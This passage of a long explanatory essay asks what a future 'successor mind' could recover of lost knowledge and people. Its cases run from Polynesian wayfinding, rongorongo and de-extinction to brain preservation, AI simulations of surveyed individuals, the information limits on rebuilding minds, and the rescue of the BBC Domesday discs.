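$$\tan\theta=\frac{d}{L/2-x}$$

At the start the reference island is 45 degrees off the bow, and at the end it is 135 degrees off, a change of 90 degrees, or eight star points. The first two points take about 29 miles and the next two only 21, so the navigator has to know how the steps vary on each route. He usually can't see the island. Tracking it adds no information to his estimates of speed and time, but it gives him a way to keep them in his head.

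Birds make the destination easier to find. Noddies and white terns fish at sea by day and return to land at night. If an island is 20 kilometres wide and its birds fish up to 40 kilometres offshore, a navigator who recognises them has a target 100 kilometres wide.

### Mau Piailug guides Hōkūleʻa to Tahiti

The founders of the Polynesian Voyaging Society wanted to test whether ancient Polynesians could have settled their islands on purpose, since some scholars thought they had drifted there. In 1975 the society launched Hōkūleʻa, a double-hulled canoe 19 metres long. Its designer took the shape largely from drawings by early European visitors, but the builders used plywood and fibreglass.

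They had no navigator, so they turned to Mau Piailug, from the small island of Satawal. He had learned by rote from his elders and become a master navigator by eighteen. Custom discouraged him from teaching outsiders, but he agreed to help. Ke Alakaʻi, a student news outlet in Hawaii, reports that Piailug had never been to Tahiti and said he trusted his ancestors' teachings.

Astronomy gives a reason why those teachings still worked so far from home. If δ is how far a star lies north of the celestial equator and φ is the observer's latitude, the star rises at an angle A from north, where

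$$\cos A=\frac{\sin\delta}{\cos\varphi}$$

The canoe's name is the Hawaiian name for Arcturus, a star with a declination of about 19 degrees. Arcturus rises 70.5 degrees from north at Satawal, 69.2 at Honolulu and 69.7 at Tahiti. These bearings differ by at most 1.3 degrees, while a star point covers 11.25. Piailug still had to adapt, because stars nearer the poles shift more and the North Star is below the horizon south of the equator.

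Hōkūleʻa left Hawaii on 1 May 1976 and reached Tahiti on 4 June, after some 4,000 kilometres. The voyage was unhappy, and six of the 17 crew members stopped doing their duties. Piailug, the master navigator, went home from Tahiti, and the canoe returned to Hawaii with the help of instruments. He had shown that the voyage was possible without them, but no Hawaiian could yet repeat it.

### How Nainoa Thompson learned

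Nainoa Thompson, a young Hawaiian crew member, tried to teach himself to navigate from books, planetarium sessions and short trips in Hawaiian waters, according to ZME Science. In 1978 Hōkūleʻa set out for Tahiti again but capsized within hours, and crew member Eddie Aikau died after paddling for help. The accident happened in rough seas close to home, so it is little evidence of how well Thompson could navigate. But it convinced him that the crew needed a teacher, and he went to find Piailug.

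Thompson asked to learn in the traditional way. Piailug told him to write things down instead, because an adult could not learn the way Piailug had as a child.

In 1980 Thompson navigated to Tahiti and back, with Piailug aboard to watch. As Thompson tells it, Piailug corrected him once. Near the end of the outward voyage, a seabird flew past in the morning, when birds normally head out to sea. Thompson concluded that the island lay behind them and turned the canoe around. Piailug told him to turn around again and follow the bird. He had noticed a small fish in its beak, and since it was the nesting season, the bird was probably taking food home to its chick.

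Thompson could not have learned this in a planetarium, and Piailug might not have thought to mention it in a lesson on shore. The builders in Collins's laser study similarly left out things they didn't know a visitor needed.

### What was old and what was new

Piailug supplied the compass, the reading of swells, and the judgement needed to combine them. But he taught a Micronesian practice, and nobody knows how closely it matched what Hawaiian navigators did six centuries earlier. Written records offer a partial check. The Spanish captain José Andía y Varela, who visited Tahiti in 1774, reported that pilots there divided the horizon into sixteen parts and steered by particular stars at night. The method he described resembles Piailug's in outline, but nobody could learn to find an island from his report.

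Thompson added the rest. According to *Polynesian Wayfinding*, he studied the sky with Will Kyselka at the Bishop Museum's planetarium in Honolulu, and oceanography and meteorology at the University of Hawaii. He also devised a Hawaiian version of the star compass. One of the newer methods uses the Southern Cross to identify the latitude of Hawaii. When the Cross is upright there, the distance between its top and bottom stars equals the distance from the bottom star to the horizon.

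This rule works well today, but because the Earth's axis wobbles slowly, the Cross now lies nearly four degrees further south in the sky than it did in 1300. A navigator using the rule then would have looked for Hawaii about 400 kilometres too far north. So at least this part of the modern method can't be what the ancient navigators did.

Later voyages were a demanding test of the method. The crew of an escort boat tracked the canoe's true position without telling the navigator, so that his estimates could be compared with the actual course afterwards. From 1985 to 1987 Hōkūleʻa sailed more than 16,000 miles, to New Zealand and back. Thompson began training other navigators in 1992. In 1999 he and his crew found Rapa Nui, which is about 24 kilometres long and some 2,000 kilometres from its nearest inhabited neighbour.

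These voyages show that the method works and that Polynesians could have made such journeys deliberately. Thompson says in *Wayfinding* that the 1980 voyage differed from the first because people from Hawaii guided, captained and crewed the canoe.

Some of the old voyagers' materials were harder to replace than their skill. Around 1990 the society searched Hawaii's forests for two native koa trees large enough to make the hulls of another canoe, and found none. It used spruce logs that Native Alaskans donated.

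### How Rapa Nui lost its readers

Outsiders first noticed rongorongo in 1864, when a missionary on Easter Island saw wooden tablets covered with rows of small carved figures, including people, birds, fish and plants. The disaster that ended its use had already begun. In 1862 and 1863, slave raiders from Peru took about 1,500 people, reportedly including many of the men who could read the tablets. A few survivors came back and brought smallpox. By 1877 only about 110 people lived on the island.

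*Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* reports DNA from 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950, and rejects a severe population collapse in the 1600s, when an older theory held that the islanders had destroyed their own society by exhausting its resources. The script may therefore still have been in full use a few decades before people abroad began to collect it.

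In *The invention of writing on Rapa Nui (Easter Island)*, Ferrara, Tassoni and colleagues (2024) count 27 surviving inscribed objects, none of them on the island. Missionaries saved most of these, but other inscribed objects were deliberately destroyed.

### Readings that didn't match the tablets

For a few decades, collectors could still question people who had grown up around the tablets. Florentin-Étienne Jaussen, the Bishop of Tahiti, received his first tablet in 1868, wrapped in a long cord of human hair. The next year he found Metoro, a labourer from Rapa Nui who was said to know the inscriptions by heart, and wrote down what Metoro chanted over four tablets.

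Nearly a century later, the German ethnologist Thomas Barthel compared the chants with passages that several tablets share. On one tablet, Metoro had read one side forwards and the other backwards. He had also read a lunar calendar backwards without recognising the sign for the full moon.

William Thomson, an American naval paymaster, tried again in 1886 with an old man named Ure Vaʻe Iko, who had served the last king said to know the script. Ure refused to read because his Christian teachers had forbidden it, and he hid in the hills. Thomson's party caught him at home on a stormy night, gave him drink, and showed him photographs of the bishop's tablets. He recited fluently, but he moved along the lines at a pace that didn't fit the number of signs, and when someone swapped in a photograph of another tablet, he continued the same story.

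When Thomson accused him of fraud, Ure replied that people had forgotten what the individual signs meant but still knew each tablet by its appearance, just as a person might recognise a book in a foreign language and be sure what it contained. He may well have been telling the truth. Some of his chants are probably genuine old texts, but one includes Tahitian phrases about money and the French flag, which can't have come from an ancient tablet.

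Jaussen could have run a better test while more of the older islanders were alive, by asking two people who had not spoken to each other to read a tablet neither had seen before. If their readings had matched, they could almost certainly read it. By 1914, when the archaeologist Katherine Routledge looked for informants, the best she could find was an old man in the island's leper colony. He drew some signs for her but explained little, and he died within weeks.

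### The one passage that people understand

In the 1950s Barthel identified part of the tablet called Mamari as a lunar calendar. It contains a long series of crescents with a full-moon sign in the middle. A recurring group of four signs, ending in a fish on a line, divides the crescents into eight sets. The fish points up in the four groups before the full moon and down in the four after it. If each fish were equally likely to point either way, such a neat split would happen about once in 128 tries.

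The names of the nights provide further evidence. *Computational analysis reveals historical trajectory of East-Polynesian lunar calendars* (Valério, Tamburini and Corazza, 2025) compares 49 lists of these names from across eastern Polynesia, including four from Rapa Nui. Most people stopped using the calendar after Europeans introduced their own, but islanders and visitors wrote the names down in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. On Rapa Nui, two runs of nights were numbered rather than individually named, *kokore* one to six and, later in the month, *kokore* one to five. On the tablet, runs of six and five crescents have no extra signs beside them, while several of the other crescents do.

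So scholars know what the passage is for, but they can't read it aloud. Some of the extra signs may spell the names of nights through puns, like the pun on "fish" and "star" in the proposed Tamil reading of the Indus script. If so, the calendar could partly serve as a parallel text. Bender (2026) reports in *Researchers study how lunar calendars link across the Pacific* that Valério is still studying such calendars and the tablets.

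*The Discovery of a Second Lunar Calendar on Rongorongo Tablet C (Mamari)* (2026) proposes that the same tablet has another calendar, with 29 plant-like "buds" as counterparts to the 31 "nights" of the first. The preprint suggests it could record either a farming cycle or months of alternating length. A count of 29 could easily arise by chance on a long tablet, so the proposal needs a closer match with something known, such as the numbered nights.

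### How old is the script?

Ferrara and colleagues radiocarbon-dated four tablets in Rome. Three were made of wood from the eighteenth or nineteenth century, although the dates are imprecise. For one of them, the most likely range was 1934 to 1977, which the researchers had to reject because missionaries had taken the tablet from the island in 1869. The tree that supplied the fourth tablet probably fell between 1493 and 1509, more than two centuries before Europeans arrived.

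If someone carved the fourth tablet soon after that, the islanders invented writing on their own, which very few peoples have done. But the tree seems to be a kind of *Podocarpus*, which never grew on the island. The wood may have drifted ashore or arrived centuries later as part of a European ship. The islanders had few trees and often reused timber. Ferrara and colleagues argue that the carving need not be much later than the felling, but accept that the age of the wood gives only the earliest possible date. Three other tablets may come from the same board, so old dates for those would not be separate evidence.

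### Could better inference read the tablets?

Hawaii and Rapa Nui both had objects and chants left over from the lost practice, but only the Hawaiian navigators had a living teacher. They could also test their methods without a teacher, by seeing whether a canoe reached the island. In 1965 the sailor David Lewis steered a catamaran from Tahiti to New Zealand without instruments, relying on what he had read about the old methods. A successor mind could probably relearn the skill without such accounts, by observing the stars, swells and (if they survive) birds, which behave much as they always have. But it couldn't learn from the ocean which star names a Hawaiian pilot chanted to his son.

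The meaning of a written sign is more like those names, because no experiment can show which word or sound the islanders meant by a bird sign. The evidence has to come from the tablets and whatever people recorded about them.

Paul Horley has made new tracings of every rongorongo inscription and found many details that earlier copyists missed, according to the Kon-Tiki Museum. Barthel listed about 600 signs, but Konstantin Pozdniakov compared passages that recur on different tablets and concluded that 52 basic signs account for 99.7 percent of the texts. About 15,000 legible signs survive. By the unicity-distance calculation, that would be plenty for decipherment if they spelled out ordinary speech in a known Polynesian language, but much of the text is repetition and the island's old language is poorly recorded.

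Zenil and Uthamacumaran (2026), in *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods*, looked for structure in 13 tablets without trying to read them. Their program predicted each sign from the one before, which took 8.12 bits per sign with the lines in their usual order. The figure rose to 8.22 bits when they reversed randomly chosen lines, but was 8.12 again when they reversed every line. So the lines follow a consistent direction, but this test can't show which one.

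They also trained a program to recognise where lines end and tested it on three tablets left out of the training. Given a real line ending and another gap between signs, it picked the real one 51 percent of the time, barely above chance. A similar program managed 84 percent on the Voynich manuscript, an undeciphered book from medieval Europe. The poor result is only weak evidence against rongorongo being writing, because a carver may have started a new line only when he ran out of wood.

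A successor's prospects depend mainly on what the signs recorded. If they stood for sounds or words, the successor could use the calendar to propose readings for a few signs, test them on the other tablets, and draw on the written records of Polynesian languages. Several people have already announced readings that failed such tests. In 1995 the linguist Steven Fischer said that most of the texts were creation chants in which one thing mates with another to produce a third. On the inscribed staff that was his main evidence, at most 63 of 113 sequences fully fit the pattern.

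The ethnographer Alfred Métraux thought the tablets were memory aids. *Population structure drives cultural diversity in finite populations* quotes his conclusion that each sign went with a phrase or sentence in a chant, and that chanters could use one tablet with many different chants. A tablet would then have worked somewhat like a band's set list. The band can use the list to remember what to play next, but someone who has never heard the songs can't get the tunes from it.

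If Métraux was right, most of the words of the chants were never written on the tablets. A successor might still work out that one passage lists a line of ancestors, as two Russian scholars suggested in the 1950s, and it might match a few tablets to chants that visitors wrote down. The other chants were lost when the people who had memorized them died in the 1860s.

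## Rebuilding human beings from DNA, brains and personal records

A successor mind that could bring back one of the Rapa Nui chanters could ask him to sing what was on his tablets instead of having to decipher them. Hans Moravec thought such reconstruction would become possible. In a passage from *Mind Children* quoted in The New Atlantis, he points out that archaeologists already make plausible inferences about historical figures from old documents, potsherds and X-rays of mummies. "Superintelligent archaeologists" who could measure buried objects atom by atom might rebuild the long dead "in near-perfect detail at any stage of their life". They could use a person's genetic code, film, handwriting, medical records and the memories of people who had known her.

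Alexey Turchin, who writes about life extension and the long-term future, calls this indirect mind uploading. It builds a model of a person's mind from the traces she left, whereas direct uploading would scan her brain. *Digital Immortality* (Turchin, 2018) compares the task to finding the rule behind a string of numbers. Anyone who sees 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 can guess the rule, because it is much simpler than the string. Turchin accepts that this method could not recover a brain's wiring, which he estimates would take about 10^17 bits to describe, thousands of times more than everything a person says and does in 70 years. He hopes instead for a model that behaves as the person did, whatever it is made of.

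Turchin arrives at odds of 1 in 64 by giving six conditions a probability of one half each, including that a benevolent superintelligence arrives and that it decides to revive the dead. He chose one half mostly because the real probabilities are unknown, and he suspects that the true chances are better. Research on extinct animals, preserved brains and living volunteers gives a firmer idea of what each kind of evidence could contribute.

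### Reading a genome from broken pieces

DNA starts to break up when an animal dies, faster in warm or damp places and more slowly in cold, dry ones. In 2012 Morten Allentoft and colleagues measured the rate in 158 leg bones of moa, the extinct giant birds of New Zealand, from ground that averages about 13 °C. They estimated that a stretch of DNA 242 letters long has an even chance of staying whole for 521 years. If the breaks fall at random, the average length L of the surviving pieces after t years is

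$$L=\frac{1}{kt},\qquad k=\frac{\ln 2}{242\times 521}\approx 5.5\times10^{-6}\text{ per letter per year}$$

That gives an average of about 180 letters after 1,000 years and 18 after 10,000. Pieces shorter than about 30 letters are of little use because they fit too many places in a genome, and at this rate the average falls to 30 after about 6,000 years. Bones vary a great deal, though, and DNA lasts much longer in the cold. *De-Extinction*, a 2018 review, mentions genomes from fossils up to 700,000 years old, and researchers have since recovered mammoth DNA more than a million years old from Siberian permafrost.

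The Christmas Island rat died out only about 120 years ago. In *Probing the genomic limits of de-extinction in the Christmas Island rat* (2022), Jianqing Lin and colleagues pieced its genome together by matching the fragments to the genome of a close relative, the living brown rat. They failed to recover nearly 5 percent of the genome; 26 genes were missing and 1,661 were less than 90 percent complete. Genes for immune response and smell were most affected. Such genes tend to evolve quickly, so the gaps are probably more common in the DNA that made this rat different from other rats. Tom Gilbert, one of the team, told the Center for Evolutionary Hologenomics (2022) that nobody will ever create an animal whose genome fully matches the lost one.

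Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Genomic Limits of De-Extinction*, tried again with the black rat, a better match, and still could not recover 3.44 percent of the genome. Their simulations suggest that reading more DNA would not close the gap, partly because some fragments have no recognisable counterpart in the living relative. Some of the missing genome may therefore already be in the collected DNA, just as museum fossils held evidence of dinosaurs' colours before anyone could read it. A successor with better methods might be able to place those fragments.

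A successor would have an easier task with people, provided it had complete human genomes to compare the DNA fragments with. When Lin and colleagues cut up a brown rat genome in a simulation and matched the pieces to that same genome, they covered more than 99 percent of it. With a tooth or bone that wasn't too old, a successor could probably recover a dead person's genome better than any other part of them.

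### The dire wolf dispute

Making an animal takes more than its DNA sequence. In April 2025, the company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that vanished about 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had compared ancient dire wolf DNA with that of living relatives, then made 20 edits across 14 genes in grey wolf cells. They put the edited nuclei into dog eggs, and surrogate dogs gave birth to three large pups with thick white fur.

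Many biologists reject the name "dire wolf" for Colossal's pups. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne (2026) writes in *Colossal Biosciences continues to tout its faux “dire wolves”* that dire wolves and gray wolves differ at 12 million DNA letters. If each edit changed one of those letters, Colossal addressed one difference in 600,000. According to *Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells in Non-Model Species*, a 2026 review, the company selected its edits for visual resemblance. The pups' white coats therefore can't confirm that dire wolves were white.

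*Reconstructing traits, not restoring lineages* (Davinack and Daniels, 2026) argues that even a perfect genome would not bring back an extinct species, because a species is a line of descent. The dire wolf's line split from the grey wolf's about 5.7 million years ago and then ended, and an edited grey wolf still descends from grey wolves. The paper concedes that someone who defines a species by its role in nature might accept a good enough replacement. Colossal takes a similar position when it calls its edited wolves "functional de-extinction". To support that claim, the company would have to show that they live as dire wolves did, but it keeps them on a guarded reserve, and nobody has ever observed how dire wolves hunted.

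Colossal announced two more pups on 1 December 2026. Baer was born on 26 September and Ghost on 30 October, and each should grow about 30 percent heavier than a common grey wolf (Kluger, 2026, *Two New Dire Wolf Puppies Boost Colossal Biosciences' Quest*). The scientists edited the same genes as before but started from a different grey wolf, partly to see whether the edits have the same effect in another animal (National Geographic, 2026, *What a New Litter of 'Dire Wolves' Reveals About the Future*). Vincent Lynch, a biologist at the University at Buffalo, still calls the result a genetically modified grey wolf.

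Khaleesi, one of the earlier pups, has male chromosomes but developed outwardly female anatomy, and she can't reproduce. Her makers didn't foresee this, even though they had chosen every edit and had the donor's cells in the laboratory.

### What a human genome leaves out

Colossal could start from living wolves, but after human extinction the closest living relative would be the chimpanzee, so a successor would probably have to build a human cell from scratch or find a preserved one. Fertility clinics store large numbers of frozen embryos, some of which have produced healthy babies after about thirty years. Davinack and Daniels treat frozen embryos as a separate case, because an embryo already belongs to the human lineage and its development is only delayed. A person who grew from one would be human by descent as well as by DNA. But the tanks need regular topping up with liquid nitrogen,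 so the embryos would spoil if a successor neglected them for its first year.

Embryos, or a clone grown from an old tooth, could bring back humans, but not any particular human who had lived. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, estimates that human DNA holds about a billion bits of information, and says that what a person learns is stored instead in the changeable connections between nerve cells. Even identical twins, who have the same DNA and usually the same upbringing, don't have each other's memories.

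A clone of a Rapa Nui chanter would not know any chants. He would speak whatever language the machines spoke to him, and would have no grandfather to learn from, no rivals and no audience that knew the words. Unlike the parents who revived Hebrew, the machines might also have to learn from books how to raise a child.

Turchin and Chernyakov, in *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, suggest supplying the upbringing too. A successor would take the person's DNA, simulate a childhood under the same conditions, and correct the simulation wherever it departed from the known facts. To recreate those conditions, the successor would have to know details such as which stories the child heard and who frightened her, which the genome doesn't contain. They expect the method to work for people who lived in an age of constant recording, but think it would fail for anyone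 who died before a certain date, because uncertainty about the past grows so quickly.

### What a preserved brain keeps

If learning changes the connections between nerve cells, a successor would do better with the brain itself. An ordinary corpse is little help, since the fine structure of the brain starts to break down soon after death. The best current method to prevent this is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. A chemical fixative locks the molecules in place, and then a kind of antifreeze allows deep cooling without ice crystals. This preserves the connections between cells and probably the positions of most proteins and other large molecules. But it stops all activity, and the differences in electric charge and chemical concentration that drive the cells disappear.

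Much of a person's mind may survive the loss of the brain's electrical activity. *Structural brain preservation* cites operations in which surgeons cool a patient until this activity stops. These patients wake up with their long-term memories and personality largely intact, as do some people rescued after avalanches. Short-term memory probably depends on continuing activity, so a preserved brain would lack memories of its owner's last moments. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes an experiment in which tiny worms still showed learned behaviour after being frozen and revived. These worms have about 300 nerve cells, compared with about 86 billion in a human, and no other group has repeated the result.

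In all these cases the brain started working again, and its owner recalled the memories. Reading a memory from a brain that will never restart is a different task. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists on whether this could be done in theory, assuming perfect preservation. The median respondent gave a 41 percent chance that the preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories.

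The answers behind that median clustered around 75 percent and around 10 percent. About 70 percent of respondents agreed that memories lie mainly in the pattern and strength of the connections, but they disagreed about what level of detail reading them would require. The survey may also have attracted people already interested in the subject. Only 12 percent of the memory specialists and 7 percent of the other neuroscientists who received invitations responded, and one of the three researchers works for a foundation that promotes preservation. Recovering "some memories" is also a low bar, since a password or the route through a maze would count.

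A successor with a perfectly preserved brain could see its whole structure but would have to work out what that structure represented, much as scholars of Linear A can see the signs but have to work out what they stand for. When asked what a reader might need besides a snapshot of the structure, 46.5 percent of the neuroscientists chose measurements of the brain in action, and 43 percent chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. Researchers today can get both from living volunteers. A successor would have to rely on animals, human brain tissue that it grew itself, or preserved people whose lives were well documented. The brain of someone who had kept a detailed diary would be the most helpful, because the successor could compare the brain's structure with the experiences the diary described.

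Only a few hundred people have had their bodies or heads frozen, mostly by older methods that do more damage to the brain. Turchin and Chernyakov mention that an institute in Moscow probably still has 34,000 slices of Lenin's brain, but they warn that the chemicals used on brains in the past seem to have damaged the connections between neurons.

### Predicting people from what they say about themselves

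Far more people leave records than leave brains, and researchers can test how much of a person a record captures while that person is alive. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives for roughly two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, told it to imitate that person, and compared the model's answers to survey questions with the person's own. People don't always give the same answers twice, so the participants answered the questions again two weeks later.

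The first version of the study reported that the simulations were 85 percent as accurate as the participants' second attempts. A revised version, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, provides a comparison for that figure. Its questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour.

| Basis for predicting a person's answers | Answers matched |
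|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Someone who knew nothing about the individuals and always gave the most common answer would be 75 percent as accurate as the people themselves, so 85 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Still, the interview and survey together close two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the consistency of people's own answers. This is a real success, because the model was learning about particular people and not only about people like them.

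The participants also played games in which they could share or keep real money. The interviews and surveys did not help predict what each person would do, and the simulations were no more accurate than a guess that everyone would behave like the average player. The simulated players also chose the highest-paying option more often than the real players did.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) set a harder test for digital twins, which are AI models of particular living people. They built each twin from a person's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies on subjects from hiring to luxury goods. They compared the 1,784 people who took part with their twins on 164 measures.

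The average correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they modeled was 0.20, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation between people. Twins given only 14 background facts, such as age and political party, had a correlation of 0.15. When scored on how close each answer came to the person's own, the full twins got 74.8 percent and the twins with only background facts got 74.6 percent.

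The twins were not especially good at matching human averages either. On 105 of the 164 measures, their average differed from the human average by more than chance would explain. A researcher could have estimated the average opinion about as well by asking eight or ten people.

The two studies differ partly because they asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues removed questions that the interviews had covered too directly, but they still asked mostly about politics, religion, family and work, which people discuss when they tell their life story. Peng and colleagues put people in situations that their earlier answers hardly covered. Better models and richer records also help. Peng and colleagues had found that digital twins rely on stereotypes, but the simulations built from interviews and surveys agreed with the person they modeled 73 percent of the time and with a generic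 simulation 64 percent of the time.

The simulated people were still too alike, as restored gravestones would be if an editor filled every gap with the most likely word. Their answers varied less than those of the real people, and their attitudes matched their politics more closely.

All these volunteers were alive and had agreed to describe themselves. The New Atlantis asks readers to imagine simulating Isaac Newton's mother. One short letter from her to her son survives, from 1665, in which she mentions some cloth and sends her love. The magazine also argues that even rich records are mostly external. A cinema ticket proves at most that someone saw a film, and an email contains what its writer wanted another person to read. This is a reasonable objection to inferring motives directly from the facts, though the interviews suggest that a good model can infer a fair amount about people's attitudes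 from such material. It can't infer specific facts that nobody mentioned, such as the name of a childhood dog.

### Every mind that fits the record

Some people who hope for technological resurrection argue that it could work even when evidence is missing. They reason that the number of possible human minds is finite because a brain has a limited size. A powerful enough computer could generate all of them and discard those that contradict the record, and the dead person would certainly be among those left.

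To see how many would be left, suppose that it takes M bits to specify one mind, beyond what all human minds have in common, and that every combination of those bits is a possible and equally likely mind. There are then 2^M minds. A record of R bits can take at most 2^R forms, so even if it repeats nothing and contains nothing irrelevant, it divides the minds into at most 2^R groups. The average group has at least this many members:

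$$N=\frac{2^{M}}{2^{R}}=2^{M-R}$$

With a mind of 10^11 bits and a record of 10^9, N is 2 to the power of 99 billion, a number with about 30 billion digits. A record of 10^9 bits would also be very large for one person. One of the two-hour interviews came to about 6,500 words, or roughly 36,000 bits if each letter of English carries about one bit. Reaching 10^9 bits would take nearly 28,000 such interviews, or nineteen years of eight-hour days, and the person would have to say something new throughout.

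Whether a person could be rebuilt from these remains depends heavily on how much information a mind contains, which nobody knows. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that people can consciously remember about 10^9 bits. Turchin thinks the part of a mind worth saving may be only about 10 megabytes, or 8 × 10^7 bits.

| What has to match | Bits in the mind | Bits in the record | Minds that fit |
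|---|---|---|---|
| The brain's wiring | 10^17 | 10^9 | A number with 30 million billion digits |
| The mind in the example above | 10^11 | 10^9 | A number with 30 billion digits |
| Landauer's conscious memory | 10^9 | 8 × 10^7 | A number with about 280 million digits |
| Turchin's essential memories | 8 × 10^7 | 8 × 10^7 | Perhaps only one |

The contents of a real mind are correlated. Someone who speaks French, for example, probably knows some French songs, so a successor that understood people well could rule out most combinations at once. This lowers M, perhaps by a great deal. But even if such knowledge removed nine-tenths of the 10^11 bits, the number of remaining possible minds would still have 2.7 billion digits.

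Faster computers would not help much. Generating 10^100 minds a second would shorten the number of seconds required by a hundred digits, out of billions. Even with unlimited computing power, the successor couldn't tell which mind was the right one. A list of every four-digit number contains the code for your bank card, but it doesn't help a thief work out which number is the code. By the data processing inequality, generating candidates adds no information about the dead woman beyond what the record already contains.

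The successor could let all the candidates live. One of them would remember the original woman's life correctly, but neither she nor the successor could know that she was the one. The others would remember marriages and crimes that never happened.

Turchin and Chernyakov propose a less demanding version, in which the successor makes one mind and fills the gaps at random. They argue that, with enough parallel worlds, whoever it creates will match somebody who lived in one of them. Successors in those worlds would do the same, so between them they would bring everybody back. The proposal depends on parallel worlds, which nobody has observed. They also recognise that filling in a whole mind at random would not help a mourner who wants her own brother.

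### Is a near match enough?

Defenders reply that a copy doesn't have to match the original exactly, since everyone changes a little from day to day. Turchin offers two standards. Under the strict one, a copy is the same person if it differs from her by no more than she changes overnight, which he puts very roughly at 0.1 percent of her personal data. Under the mild one, the copy may differ as much as if she had forgotten the past year. People do recover from illnesses with that much memory loss, and their families still consider them the same people.

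Information theory gives the least information needed for a near match. If a share d of a mind's M bits may be wrong, and all the bits matter equally, the record has to supply at least

$$M\,[1-h(d)]\ \text{bits},\qquad h(d)=-d\log_2 d-(1-d)\log_2(1-d)$$

If 0.1 percent of the reconstructed bits may be wrong, the information required falls by only about 1 percent. If 10 percent may be wrong, it falls by roughly half, to 53 billion bits for a 10^11-bit mind, or 53 times what a 10^9-bit record holds. The best possible reconstruction from that record would get about 56 percent of the bits right, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

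So tolerating errors doesn't make the proposal workable if all the bits count equally. Turchin's better argument is that some bits matter more than others. He wants to save facts that are unique to a person, predict what she will do, and matter to her or to others. He counts his own preference for Vermeer over Raphael among these facts, but not the exact minute his alarm clock rings. If a few million such facts make a person who she is, and the rest is common to all humans or forgotten within a week, a good record might be enough.

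The interview study gives this some support. When Park and colleagues deleted 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy in predicting survey answers fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, so a little information about a person can be enough to predict many of their answers. But a survey asks everyone the same questions, so it can't measure how well a model captures what only one person knew. Much of what her friends would miss about her may be knowledge of that kind.

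Somebody also has to judge whether a replica is close enough to the original. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has kept boxes of his late father's letters in the hope of building a replica of him, and has said it could be more like his father than his father would be if he had lived. Kurzweil could at least notice a wrong joke or a missing habit, but his check would not be independent if the replica were built partly from his own memories. Turchin and Chernyakov describe a form of resurrection that only has to meet the expectations of people who knew the dead person, and they note that the task becomes simpler if some of those expectations are lost. By that standard, people become easier to bring back as others forget them, and any replica would pass once everyone who knew them is dead.

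The Rapa Nui chanters died more than 150 years ago, and nobody recorded their voices. A successor might find a chanter's DNA in a grave on the island. It could then make a man with the same face and teach him verses in convincing old Rapanui that fitted the signs on a tablet. The successor would have written those verses itself, though nobody would be left to object to the performance.

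## Digital records and trained models: what the present would leave a successor

In the earlier cases, strangers had to work from whatever happened to survive. Optimists can argue that a successor mind would not be a stranger, because people would have trained it on their own writing, and that it could keep every word. In one online discussion of AI catastrophe, a participant took comfort in the idea that the AI would keep humanity's memories and might even simulate them. Another participant thought such a machine could scatter trillions of copies of itself across space, with enough error correction to prevent any loss until black holes start to evaporate.

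A successor that inherited our digital records and trained models would avoid many of the obstacles that defeated earlier investigators. If it already read Greek, English and Tamil, it wouldn't have to decipher them, and it could learn what people meant by "a moderate oven" from thousands of other recipes. Popular books exist in millions of copies, and digital copying avoids the errors that accumulated when scribes copied texts by hand. A computer can store each file with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents that almost certainly changes if even one letter does. If a copy doesn't match its checksum, the computer can discard it and make another from a good one, so the hundredth copy can be identical to the first.

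Video preserves much that nobody wrote down. It can record a habit that its subject would never think to mention, such as a physicist greasing a thread on the bridge of his nose. Researchers who tried random YouTube addresses estimated that the site held nearly 15 billion videos by mid-2024.

All this depends on someone keeping the copies readable, and people have sometimes struggled to do that for twenty years.

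### The BBC Domesday discs

William the Conqueror ordered a survey of England at Christmas 1085, and his officials carried it out the next year. Anyone who knows the scribes' abbreviated Latin can still read the resulting Domesday Book. For the book's 900th anniversary, the BBC made a new survey on video discs. More than a million people took part, according to the Science Museum Group, and over 10,000 schools photographed and described their neighbourhoods.

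*Domesday Redux* (Ariadne, 2003), by three of the people who later rescued the project, explains what it took to read the discs. The discs held pictures as analogue video, with text and data in the part of the signal that normally carried sound. A user needed a special Philips player, a BBC Master computer with an extra processor, and a chip that made the player look like a floppy disk to the software. The package cost £4,000 or £5,000, depending on the account, and only about 1,000 sold. Manufacturers soon moved on to other formats. By February 2002 the broadcaster Loyd Grossman was citing the discs as an example of how valuable records could disappear.

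Adrian Pearce, a software developer, had already started to rescue them, a job that took him sixteen months. His wife had led one of the original survey teams and wanted the material for her students. He found a complete, working system in storage at Brighton, but no technical documentation. He connected the old computer to a PC and copied the files, some of which took more than 50 hours, until the strain burned out the main circuit board and he had to find another. Then he worked out the structure of 300 megabytes of raw data by looking for patterns, reading programming books of the period, and asking himself how he would have solved the same problems in 1986. The data used British, Irish and French map references, and some British and Irish ones looked identical but meant different places.

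The pictures came from a separate source, the master videotapes. Andy Finney, who had produced the original discs, searched for the tapes, and the earliest copies turned up in the loft of Peter Armstrong, the project's founder. The BBC still had machines that could play them.

A separate team at Leeds built an emulator, a program that makes a modern computer behave like the old one. They wanted to keep even the slight faults in the pictures because users in 1986 had seen them. Finney and the National Archives preferred the cleaner images from the tapes. Ariadne compares this to the argument over whether to play Bach on the piano. A successor would face the same choice, though it could easily make both versions.

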